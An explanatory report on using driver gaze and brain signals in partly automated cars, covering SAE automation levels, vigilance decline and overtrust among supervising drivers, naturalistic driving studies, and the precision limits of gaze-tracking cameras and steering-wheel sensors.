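# Using driver attention signals in automated driving, and keeping a supervising driver aware of the road

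## What the person in a partly automated car is there to do

A driver attention signal is any measurement of a car's occupant, such as eye direction or the brain's electrical activity, that software can use to judge what that person is attending to. These signals matter most in cars that automate some of the driving and leave the rest to a person. These cars can hold a lane, keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and, in some models, stop at a traffic light. Mok, Bazilinskyy and de Winter noted in *Stopping by looking* (2022) that cars with traffic light detection were already in use, with a human driver still supervising and ready to override the automation.

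Some cars also have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and able to act. Researchers have proposed going further and having the car adjust its behavior to what the person has noticed. How useful either idea is depends on what the person has to do, which differs a good deal between kinds of automation.

### Levels and roles

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers mostly call J3016, defines the six levels usually used to describe driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking as a backstop. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both (partial automation). At Level 3 (conditional automation) the car does all the driving within set limits, such as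 slow traffic on a motorway, and a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car also drives within set limits, but nobody has to be ready to take over because the car can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car does the same without those limits.

The level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One car might offer Level 2 assistance on the highway, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and the person's job changes with each feature. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the feature to do, not how well it performs, and SAE International holds that no set of outside tests could establish it. So a Level 2 feature that identified every traffic light correctly for a year would still be Level 2 if its maker relied on the driver to watch the road.

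Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who looks at the road. SAE International divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, speed control, detecting and recognising what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed but has only a limited ability to recognise events, and the driver has to do the rest. A Level 3 feature does all of these tasks.

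| | Supervising driver (Level 2) | Person ready to take over (Level 3) | Passenger (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | The car | The car |
| What the person must do | Supervise, and steer or brake whenever safety requires it | Drive when the car requests it, or after an obvious fault such as a burst tyre | Nothing |
| What happens if the person does nothing | An error by the car may go uncorrected; some cars brake to a halt if the driver shows no sign of supervising | The car drives on for at least several seconds and may then stop in its lane, but the design does not guarantee a safe stop | The car brings itself to a stable stop |

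In its one-page chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International tells drivers using Level 2 features, "You must constantly supervise these support features". Constant supervision can still include brief glances away from the road. Drivers of ordinary cars look away briefly to read a sign or tune the radio, and SAE International accepts that they can still check the road often enough to drive competently.

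At Level 3, the person must instead be what SAE International calls receptive, which it explains with a fire alarm. People can hear the alarm and leave the building without having watched it beforehand. Similarly, the person in a Level 3 car may look away from the road as long as they would notice a takeover request, the car's warning that they must resume driving (J3016 calls this a "request to intervene"). Suppose a traffic-jam feature works only on motorways, and the route leaves by a slip road that ends at a traffic light. The car has to issue the request early enough for the person to be driving before the feature reaches its limit. The section on handing back control covers how much time people need.

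Marketing terms such as "Level 2-Plus" suggest a half-way role, which the people who revised J3016 rejected. "There are no in-betweens!" one of them told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the association's magazine. The 2021 definitions were still in use in 2025, when a European glossary entry, FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), repeated the J3016 wording for the Level 3 role.

These roles are duties, which people still have even when they neglect them. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and under J3016, a person who improperly falls asleep in charge of a Level 3 car must still answer a takeover request. Someone who knows a car's automation level therefore knows who should be watching, but can't tell from it whether anyone is. SAE International sees monitoring the user mainly as a defence against misuse and over-reliance. It considers monitoring useful chiefly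 at Levels 2 and 3, because a Level 4 car can reach a safe stop without help.

### A red light that the car misreads

Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a junction in town when the light ahead changes from green to yellow to red. The car's camera captures the red light, but the software classifies it as green, so the car holds its speed. Low sun may have washed out the lamp, or the software may have picked out the signal for the neighbouring lane.

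No warning sounds when the car misreads a light with high confidence, because the software cannot distinguish that misreading from a correct reading. A broken radar sensor can set off an alert because the system can detect the fault. Warnings cover only the failures that the car can detect in itself, so somebody or something else has to notice the light.

If a Level 2 car misreads a red light, the supervising driver must brake. In a Level 3 car the same misreading would be the system's failure, and the person might be reading a book, as they are allowed to do. They must respond to evident faults without waiting for a request, but SAE International has in mind faults like a tyre blowing out, which a person can feel through the seat, unlike a misread light. A Level 4 passenger has no duty at all. Either of them might still happen to look up and see that the light is red, and would then have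 information the car lacks.

An occupant can offer a second reading of the scene, which tends to fail in different circumstances from a camera's. They may know from daily experience which traffic light applies to which lane. They may also be better at judging people. In 2022, Mok and colleagues gave predicting whether a pedestrian will cross as an example of a task that was still difficult for automation. An occupant who has pedals can also stop the car.

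Braking is the plainest signal of a driver's attention, but it comes last. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second, so a signal that showed one second earlier that the driver had noticed the light would come roughly three car lengths sooner. It might also show what the driver noticed but never acted on.

### From the light to the brake pedal

Between the lamp turning red and the foot coming down there are several steps, and different sensors can observe different ones.

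Cameras can record events outside the car. Their footage also helps software interpret the driver, because a glance means little until the software can match it to something on the road. Software that detects a traffic light but gets its colour wrong can still compare the light's location with the driver's gaze, whereas software that misses the light altogether has nothing there to match to the gaze.

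The next step is perception, when the driver's eyes land on the lamp. An eye tracker can record where the eyes pointed, but this does not establish what the driver took in.

Understanding is harder to measure. The driver has to understand that the traffic light is red, that it applies to this lane and that the car is not slowing. No sensor measures this directly, so software has to infer it from the pattern of glances or from brain activity.

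Perception and understanding, together with anticipation of what comes next, are usually called situation awareness. *When is more actually better?*, by de Zwart, Jansen and colleagues, uses the definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, one of its co-authors, in which a person perceives the elements of their surroundings, comprehends what they mean and projects what they will do in the near future. At the junction, a driver perceives the red lamp, comprehends that it governs their lane and projects that the car will cross the stop line into moving traffic unless someone brakes. A driver who only perceives the lamp has no reason to intervene. The paper describes the link between awareness and safe driving as probabilistic. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely, but even complete awareness does not guarantee one, and a driver with poor awareness may avoid harm through luck.

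The driver then decides what to do, which is different when supervising. Someone driving by hand brakes on seeing a red light, but a supervising driver has to judge whether the car will brake, and may wait a moment to find out. During that wait, pedal use doesn't distinguish an attentive driver from an oblivious one.

Brain signals might make it possible to tell these steps apart. *Decoding neural correlates of cognitive states to enhance driving experience* (Chavarriaga, Uščumlić and colleagues) reviews attempts to detect them with EEG (electroencephalography), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. A driver watching a yellow light anticipates the colour that will require action, then prepares to move the foot. Both leave traces in the EEG before the foot moves. An electrode over the shin muscle can detect the movement as it begins, and a pedal sensor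 records the result.

If the car carries on towards the red light, the driver may perceive that as a mistake, and the brain's response to a perceived mistake is also visible in EEG. Chavarriaga and colleagues want to use this response to find out whether the car's behaviour matched what the driver intended. The signal comes late, because the car must first do something noticeable, but unlike a glance at the light, it is a response to the car's behaviour.

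The sequence runs in a circle, since whatever the driver does changes the scene and so changes what there is to perceive. Engineers and psychologists call this circle a loop, and the word has caused some confusion. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, point out that it can mean attending to the driving, physically controlling the vehicle, or both. A person is out of the loop, broadly, when automation is driving and they have lost track of the situation or of physical control. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, proposed a finer division:

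- In the loop: the person controls the car physically and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the person does not control the car physically but does monitor the situation.
- Out of the loop: the person does not monitor the situation, whether or not they have physical control.

On this scheme, a good supervising driver is on the loop, and a driver who has been reading messages for the last 200 metres and could not say whether there is a junction ahead is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues treat being in, on and out of the loop as regions on a continuum. They also divide the available measurements into two kinds. Sensors in the vehicle can show how far a person has physical control, and sensors directed at the person can show how far they are monitoring. In a manually driven car, steering and pedal use provide steady evidence about the driver. Automation removes most of this evidence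 just when it becomes important to know whether the driver is watching.

### Checking the person and informing the car

An attention signal can serve two purposes, and treating them as one causes much confusion. It can show whether the driver is watching, which helps determine what to do about the driver, such as sounding a warning or stopping the car. It can also help identify things on the road that the driver has seen but the software has missed or misread, so that the car can respond to them.

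How demanding a check should be depends on the person's role. For a supervising driver, Merat and colleagues see monitoring as a way to keep the person on the loop. If the person only has to answer takeover requests, the check in principle only needs to establish that they are present, awake and able to see, hear or feel the warning. But Merat and colleagues add that, given how systems actually behave, a person may need to keep monitoring to be ready to take over at all.

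Two designs that Mok and colleagues compare for a car approaching a pedestrian show the difference between the purposes. In Look to Yield, the car stops if the driver looks at the pedestrian, so the glance works as an instruction. In Look Away to Yield, the glance counts as proof that the driver is aware of the hazard, so the car may drive on, and it stops as a precaution if the driver does not look. A designer who wants to use glances at traffic lights has to make the same choice, because a look at a red light could mean that the driver has the situation under control or that the car should slow down.

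Informing the car depends on checking the person. A little arithmetic shows how. Let p be the probability that the occupant is watching the road. If the car has misread the light, a watching occupant produces some detectable signal with probability h. False alarms occur with probability f, which is the chance of the same signal when the car has read the light correctly, or when the occupant is not watching. A signal then multiplies the odds that the car has misread the light by

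1 + p(h/f − 1).

With the invented values h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a signal from an occupant who is certainly watching multiplies the odds of a misreading by 8. If there is only an even chance that they are watching, the factor falls to 4.5. If they are certainly not watching, the factor is 1, and the signal provides no information about whether there was a misreading.

Whether the occupant is watching matters even more when interpreting silence. If a watching occupant gives no signal, the odds of a misreading drop to about a fifth of what they were. If there is only an even chance that the occupant is watching, the odds drop to about three fifths, and if the occupant is not watching, silence does not change them. Software that treats silence as agreement could therefore be relying on someone who is not watching.

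The dependence is weaker for signals that rarely occur by accident. Hardly anyone stamps on the brake without a reason, so f is tiny for a hard press of the pedal, and the car can respond without first establishing where the driver was looking. Glances and brain signals are much noisier. A car using them would need to keep updating its estimate of p, because attention lapses, and does so more readily when the car is doing the driving. It would also have to weigh what it infers from these signals against what its sensors detect on the road. Chavarriaga and colleagues propose such a combination, in which the car's controller uses information about the surroundings, the driver's physiological signals and the mental states inferred from EEG to decide how much help to give.

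## Why people stop noticing while a car drives itself

The value of any signal from an occupant depends on p, the probability that they are watching the road. A supervising driver has to keep p close to 1 for the whole journey, and people are bad at this. A designer can reasonably expect the driver to look at the road most of the time and to step in when the car does something visibly odd. It is much less reasonable to rely on the driver to catch a rare, silent error, such as the car mistaking a red light for green after weeks of identifying every light correctly.

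### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns operators watching over automatic controls in industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the system for faults and taking over when one appears.

Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

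Taking over is hard because manual skills fade without use and because it takes time to understand what the process is doing. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who has to act at once has no time to do this.

Bainbridge thought automatic alarms would have to do the basic monitoring, but then somebody would have to notice when the alarm system failed. Similarly, when a car misreads a traffic light, nothing in the car detects the mistake, so the driver has to notice it.

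Better automation therefore seems to weaken supervision. The less often a system fails, the less reason its operator has to look at it and the less practice they get at running it. Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Yet most drivers of Level 2 cars learn to use them from the manual or by trial and error.

Part of Bainbridge's argument applies less well to cars. She called monitoring impossible partly because a person cannot check a computer's complex decisions as it makes them, but a driver can check a traffic light at a glance. However, a driver has much less time to respond. Some plants can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, whereas a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 40 metres to the stop line in about three seconds.

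Weaker supervision also doesn't necessarily lead to more accidents. The rate of uncorrected errors is the car's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the driver misses. In a hypothetical example, if a car errs once in 5,000 km and its driver misses one error in ten, one error goes uncorrected every 50,000 km. If a new version errs once in 50,000 km and the driver becomes less watchful and misses half of the errors, one goes uncorrected every 100,000 km. But if the new version errs once in 10,000 km and the driver still misses half, one goes uncorrected every 20,000 km. Uncorrected errors increase when the share that the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the car's error rate shrinks. This makes systems worrying when they are good enough for drivers to relax but still err fairly often.

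### Vigilance declines over time

People get worse at spotting rare events during a long watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to the review in *Underload on the Road*, most of this decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in a simulated automated car. Twenty-two young adults spent 40 minutes watching for vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, a hazard the automation could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. By the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary of the experiment. They also reacted more slowly and found the task difficult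 and stressful.

The same researchers tested 60 licensed drivers on a straight, foggy road. A stopped vehicle appeared every two or four seconds and stayed visible for about a third of a second, and roughly one in 19 stuck out into the driver's lane. Rice University (2019) reported that accuracy dropped by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes, and that even in the first ten minutes the best success rate was only about 88%. The drivers became more reluctant to press the button over time, but this cannot explain the whole decline, because they also became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

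This second experiment was meant to find out why vigilance declines. Giving drivers more vehicles to inspect should make them do worse if watching exhausts them, but better if they drift off because they have too little to do. Drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles came more often or in unpredictable places, and the researchers concluded that overload was to blame. However, the extra load did not significantly steepen the decline over time, so this is better evidence that heavy demands impair detection than that they cause the decline. *Underload on the Road* links the decline to low demand instead, and *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, also treats monotony as a possible cause. The disagreement matters to designers because the cause determines whether a driver needs a rest or something to do.

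The hazards in these simulations came far more often than errors in a production car are likely to. The 60 drivers met a dangerous vehicle every 38 or 75 seconds on average, depending on their group. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) also found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used in published driving experiments, and major differences between simulator and on-road experiments. For these reasons, a 30% drop can't safely be assumed for everyday driving.

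Road tests support the direction of the effect. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, both manually and with Level 2 automation. The drivers' performance on a separate detection task deteriorated more over time when the automation was on. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) reached the conclusion in their title, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*.

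### The mind wanders

A driver whose vigilance is declining may still be trying to watch the road. When the mind wanders, the driver is instead thinking about something else, such as dinner or an argument at work. Their eyes may still be on the road, and some drivers crash while looking straight at the hazard.

A 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute measured mind-wandering in 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. In briefings of about five minutes, 20 drivers heard only the basics, 15 learned how the system sensed the road and what it could do, and 20 learned mainly about its limits. After a short practice, they supervised a simulated car on an expressway for 15 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could, and an alert prompted the driver to take over.

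Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had thought about other things, on a scale from 0 (always thinking about driving, as in manual driving) to 100 (never thinking about it). The averages were 28 for the basic group, 29 for those who had learned how the system worked, and 39 for those who had learned its limits. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that telling drivers about a system's limits keeps their minds on the road.

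Drivers whose eyes returned more consistently from the mirrors to the road ahead reported less mind-wandering, but gaze patterns accounted for only about 11 to 13% of the variation in drivers' ratings. Those ratings also relied on drivers remembering, after an emergency, what they had been thinking about for a quarter of an hour.

The briefings had some effect on reaction times, with a median of 2.1 seconds among drivers who had learned how the system worked and 2.8 seconds among those who had learned its limits. Neither group differed reliably from the basic group, which had a median of 2.7 seconds and included one driver who took 22.9 seconds. All the drivers were reacting to an alert, so a faster reaction here might not help with a misread light, where the driver has to notice the problem unprompted.

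### Trust grows while nothing goes wrong

Trust in the automation rose in all three groups, whichever briefing they had heard. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group averages rose from 51–59 at the start to 64–72 at the end. Most of the increase came within minutes, during the short practice drive. Drivers whose trust grew more also tended to report more mind-wandering, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.3.

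It is reasonable for drivers to trust a system that works, but they overtrust it when they rely on it for more than it can do. Their experience with the system is a poor guide to when that has happened.

If a Level 2 car made one serious error every 5,000 km on average, at random, and averaged 30 km/h in town, its driver would sit through an average of 167 uneventful hours between errors. For someone who uses the system for an hour a day, that is about five and a half months. On a motorway at 100 km/h, the average would be 50 hours. The error rate and speeds are assumed for illustration, not measured from a real car.

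The probability of seeing no error over d kilometres is e^(−d/5,000). A driver who has seen none can also work out which error rates are unlikely. The last column below gives the error rate at which a car would have a 95% chance of making at least one error over that distance.

| Distance driven | Hours at 30 km/h | Drivers who have seen no error | With no errors seen, a driver can rule out a rate worse than |
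|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 33 | 82% | one in about 330 km |
| 5,000 km | 167 | 37% | one in about 1,700 km |
| 15,000 km | 500 | 5% | one in about 5,000 km |

More than a third of drivers would cover 5,000 km without seeing an error. Even then, they could not rule out that the car errs once every 2,000 km. They would need 500 hours of error-free driving in town to establish that it errs less than once in 5,000 km.

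Suppose also that the car passes one traffic light per kilometre and that all of its errors are misread lights. It then responds correctly to about 4,999 of every 5,000 lights whether or not the driver looks, so the driver learns from nearly every light that watching makes no difference.

Long error-free trips do happen. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes an owner who crossed the United States, more than 2,700 miles (about 4,300 km), without intervening. In the imaginary car above, about four drivers in ten would get that far without an error, so a trip like this does not show that a driver may stop watching.

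Drivers' behaviour changes over weeks of use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

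*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports less uniform results from 29 people who used the same system for four weeks. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. Drivers in the third group often did both from the start. Growing trust would explain the change in the first two groups, but some people evidently need no time to get comfortable.

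### Steering no longer keeps the driver informed

A driver who steers by hand has to keep looking at the road to follow bends and correct small deviations, such as those caused by wind. Controlling the speed also requires looking at traffic lights to know whether to brake or accelerate. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, though they may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in other variables.

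Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. Bainbridge described automatic controls that compensate for a failure until the failure is beyond control, so the operator sees no trend. Similarly, if a lane-keeping system steered against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, a driver with no hands on the wheel would not feel the pull.

Drivers lose involvement in steering as soon as the car takes it over, whereas boredom and trust take time to build up. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used event-related potentials (brief changes in EEG voltage tied in time to an event) and found that drivers allocated less attention even during short spells of automation. This is consistent with a loss of involvement, although an easier task might also reduce attention for other reasons.

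One remedy is to let the driver do some of the steering. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* bases its conclusion on a survey of 1,260 owners. Each of these two groups included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so that requirement alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, the owners reported their own habits, and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers.

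Drivers also need to know which driving tasks they are still responsible for. In *Eyes Off the Road*, Ekambaram Thondaiman, Omidokun and colleagues kept the automation's abilities the same for 36 simulator drivers and changed only how it grouped and displayed its functions. Drivers watched the road more steadily when the speed functions were grouped together and steering was separate. When they had to switch on every feature individually, they spent more time checking the display to see what was on.

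### Evidence from ordinary driving

In a 2021 study of Tesla owners, Morando and colleagues found that drivers using Autopilot looked away from the road more often and for longer, and took their hands off the wheel more often.

Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, which analysed four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers took up other tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when Level 2 features were on than when the features were available but off. Automation may not have caused the whole difference, because drivers choose when to switch the features on and may choose easy stretches where they would have picked up the phone anyway. An analysis by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) found that drivers with previous experience of such systems were almost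 twice as likely to be distracted with them active.

Experience made some things worse, but in the data that Klauer and colleagues analysed, experienced Level 2 users spent less time on tasks on the centre console and instrument panel than new users did.

Hands-free systems monitor the driver with a camera, and drivers adapt to that as well. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), the researcher Pnina Gershon describes "check behaviors", glances at the road just long enough to avoid a warning. Drivers who do this may know little about the junction ahead.

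Most of the recent evidence from city streets is about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that handles traffic lights and turns. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed users whose trust had grown with use. Some said their attention, or their confidence in driving manually, had changed. These accounts fit Bainbridge's argument, but interviews cannot show how much the drivers missed.

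TechSpot reported in August 2026 on an Uber driver who estimated that he relied on his car's driving software 95% of the time. On one trip in San Francisco, the car stopped for two pedestrians he had not noticed. The software performed well, but the driver supervised it poorly, and nobody would have braked if the software had also missed the pedestrians.

### Drivers who stay attentive

Some people do keep watching. TechSpot also quotes Scott Moura, a transport researcher at UC Berkeley who had used the Tesla system for about half of his driving over 16 months. He said he kept his eyes on the road the entire time and tried to anticipate how he would react. Unlike most commuters, he has a professional interest in what the car does.

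Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected a larger sample of takeovers, by 364 drivers on urban and faster roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so evidently not all of these drivers were waiting for it to disengage. But the recordings centre on takeovers, so they would miss an error that the driver never noticed unless the system happened to disengage. Wang and Zhou also excluded stops at red lights from their analysis.

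Automation that often makes mistakes can also keep drivers alert, because it gives them a reason to watch. This is the counterpart to Bainbridge's irony, in which people pay less attention to automation when it is reliable. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study of 26 safety drivers, who supervise automated vehicles for a living. The drivers coped with defective software by taking over early and by preparing to steer or brake before anything went wrong.

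The strongest claims that drivers supervise attentively come from a manufacturer. Tesla's *Article 39*, evidence prepared for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America followed a driver-monitoring warning within the previous seven seconds. This figure shows how rarely warnings preceded lane changes, so a driver who was daydreaming, or who had mastered Gershon's check behaviours, would count as attentive.

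Tesla also tracked the gaze of engineering drivers in Europe over 28,307 lane changes. Before moving right, 91.8% made at least one relevant check with the system on, compared with 81.4% when driving manually. Before moving left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. These were trained drivers, and a look at the car's screen counted as a check. Still, the data show that supervision need not reduce checking, at least among people whose job is to supervise and at moments when the car is visibly about to do something. Drivers get no such cue when the car continues towards a red light without slowing.

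Tesla also claims that assistance reduces fatigue. On North American highways in 2025, its monitors recorded 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with the system on and 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for time of day, traffic or weather. People get sleepy at night, so the figures would make the system look better if drivers used it mostly by day.

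Even if the reduction in fatigue is real, it may apply to only one kind. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* distinguishes three kinds. Active fatigue comes from sustained effort and passive fatigue from having too little to do, so automation could relieve the first while adding to the second. The participants in Greenlee's simulator found monitoring stressful, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's figures unless the two groups were doing different tasks. Greenlee's participants had to search for hazards for 40 minutes without a break, and Tesla drivers who show fewer signs of fatigue may be searching less.

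## Measuring where the driver looks and judging what they have noticed

It is hard to tell by watching a driver whether they are searching the road or merely facing it. Carmakers mostly try to do so with a camera pointed at the driver's face and software that estimates gaze direction. That estimate can be several degrees off, and the software still has to infer from it what the driver noticed.

### From the face to the traffic light

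The camera often sits above the steering column or in the instrument cluster. Infrared lamps light the driver's face, so the camera also works at night. For each picture, the software typically goes through these steps:

1. It finds the face and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. From the spacing of the landmarks, it calculates the head pose, meaning where the head is and which way it is turned.
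3. It finds the pupils and calculates how far the eyes have turned within the head. If the head points 10 degrees to the left and the eyes point another 6 degrees to the left, the gaze angle is 16 degrees.
4. It extends a line from the eyes at this angle, out through the windscreen, and works out where the line falls in the picture from the road-facing camera.
5. It searches for an object near that point, such as a traffic light, and checks that the match holds over several pictures.

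*Improving Night Time Driving Safety Using Vision-Based Classification Techniques* describes a system that can initially find the eyes only if they are fully open and the driver faces straight ahead. It then tracks the eyes from frame to frame and searches for the pupils, and each step depends on the one before. If it fails to find both pupils for long enough, it issues a warning, so a driver who turns to check a side road could set off the same alarm as one who has fallen asleep.

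Some designs do not track the eyes. The review *Gaze and Eye Tracking* describes one that estimates the general region of gaze from facial features, on the argument that this is enough to keep a driver safe. This method may well distinguish a look at the windscreen from a look at the driver's lap, but it would probably miss a glance from the car in front to a traffic light 5 degrees away, which a driver can make without moving their head.

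### How precise the gaze angle has to be

If a gaze estimate is off by e degrees, the gaze line misses a target d metres away by d × tan(e) metres. A 5-degree error at 40 m therefore puts the line about 3.5 m off target, roughly the width of a traffic lane. If each lane has its own traffic light, the software could record a look at one light as a look at the light beside it.

The table follows a car towards the stop line at 50 km/h, assuming that the signal heads stand at the line, 3.5 m apart.

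| Distance to the light | Time left | Sideways miss from a 5° error | Angle between neighbouring heads | Braking needed to stop at the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 5.8 s | 7.0 m | 2.5° | 1.2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.9 s | 3.5 m | 5.0° | 2.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.4 s | 1.7 m | 9.9° | 4.8 m/s² |

Software that picks the head nearest to the gaze line is sure to choose correctly only if the error in gaze direction is less than half the angle between the heads. An error of 5 degrees is tolerable only within about 20 m, when the car already needs to brake hard. To tell the heads apart at 40 m, when gentler braking is still enough, the software has to keep the error below about 2.5 degrees. Errors in the position of the driver's head matter much less, because placing the eyes 5 cm too far to the left shifts the gaze line by 5 cm at any distance.

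The system also has little time to measure where the driver is looking. Eyes jump from one target to the next, and each rest between jumps, called a fixation, may last only 200 milliseconds. A camera that takes 12 pictures a second, or one every 83 milliseconds, catches such a fixation in two or three pictures, and a blink could spoil one of them. Averaging the measurements from these pictures reduces random errors. Three pictures would cut a random error of 5 degrees to 5/√3, or about 2.9 degrees. A camera running at 60 pictures a second would take 12 in the same time and cut the error to about 1.4 degrees. Averaging does not reduce a constant error, such as one from a camera that has slipped out of alignment.

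Software can also use the road scene to correct the measured gaze angle. People look at vehicles and pedestrians more than at blank walls, so the software can shift a doubtful gaze line towards the nearest likely target. Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021), in *MAAD*, trained a neural network to do this from road video and gaze data to which they had added noise. When they quadrupled the noise, the network's average error grew only from about 18 to 22 pixels. But the method assumes that drivers look where people normally look, so when used to check a supervising driver, it could count a glance just beside a red light as a glance at the light.

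### Sunglasses, sunlight and different faces

The camera also has to find the driver's eyes. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review by the British transport laboratory TRL, lists glasses, facial hair, skin colour, narrow eye openings, posture and distance from the camera among the possible causes of trouble. General Motors warns in an owner's manual that sunglasses and hats may interfere with the camera for its Super Cruise system. Drivers can't use Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 feature, while wearing glasses that block infrared or have extremely dark or polarising lenses.

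Driver monitoring systems do not work equally well for everyone. In the *Adaptive automation* experiment, the eye tracker sometimes lost track of the driver's eyes, and it had more difficulty with some drivers than with others. The specification of the RVS-350, a fatigue monitor that owners can add to a vehicle, rules out people with only one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, assesses monitoring systems across a range of ages, statures, skin complexions and eyelid openings. According to Deans and colleagues, EU regulations do not explicitly require this.

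Sunlight also contains infrared, so it can interfere with the driver-facing camera even though the camera has its own infrared lamps. Low sun ahead of the car is a particular problem because it can wash out a red light in the road-facing camera's picture and also shine in the driver's face, making the driver squint or put on sunglasses. The car may then lose its measurement of the driver just when that measurement would be most useful as a second check on the light.

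Designers also have to decide what the software should do when it can't find the driver's eyes. If it treats missing eyes as eyes off the road, it will keep warning people in sunglasses even when they are watching the road, but if it ignores the missing data, it may miss a driver who is looking down at a phone with their eyelids covering their pupils. Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Drive Pilot avoid the problem by running only while the camera can determine head pose and gaze direction. Carmakers can do this because the features are optional, but it prevents drivers whose eyes the camera can't find from using them.

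Official accuracy targets are fairly modest. For 2026, Euro NCAP recommends that systems detect at least 80% of long distractions, and at least 60% of phone use and repeated short glances. It also recommends no more than one false alert per 20 hours of driving for each type of distraction, because drivers who get many false alerts may switch the system off.

### Sensors in the steering wheel

Many Level 2 cars monitor the driver's hands, either instead of the eyes or as well as them. A torque sensor measures how hard the hands twist the wheel. A capacitive sensor detects touch from the small change a hand makes to an electric field in the rim. Sunglasses and darkness affect neither sensor. Unlike a close-up of the face, a hand on the wheel is also evidence that the driver could steer at once.

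Torque is not a very good measure even of whether someone is holding the wheel. The sensor may not register hands resting lightly on the wheel, and a weight attached to the rim can produce enough torque with no hands there. Drivers who nudge the wheel so that the sensor registers their hands can also push too hard. A Tesla user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to do this without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

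Capacitive sensing means the driver no longer has to nudge the wheel, but a driver can still hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other. If a traffic light turns red, the signal from the wheel doesn't change until the driver responds. A camera is therefore better for judging what a driver has noticed, despite its errors.

### Keeping a running account of glances

The simplest use of gaze measurement is to check whether the driver is behaving like someone who is driving. Cabrall, Petrovych and Happee (2017), in *Looking at Drivers and Passengers to Inform Automated Driver State Monitoring*, put eye-tracking glasses on the driver and the front passenger during 32 trips. They used a score that rises when the eyes stray further from their usual centre or stay away longer. Passengers averaged 20.8 and drivers 15.5. But whether someone was driving accounted for only about 8% of the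 variation in scores, so the scores would be a poor basis for judging one driver on one approach to a junction.

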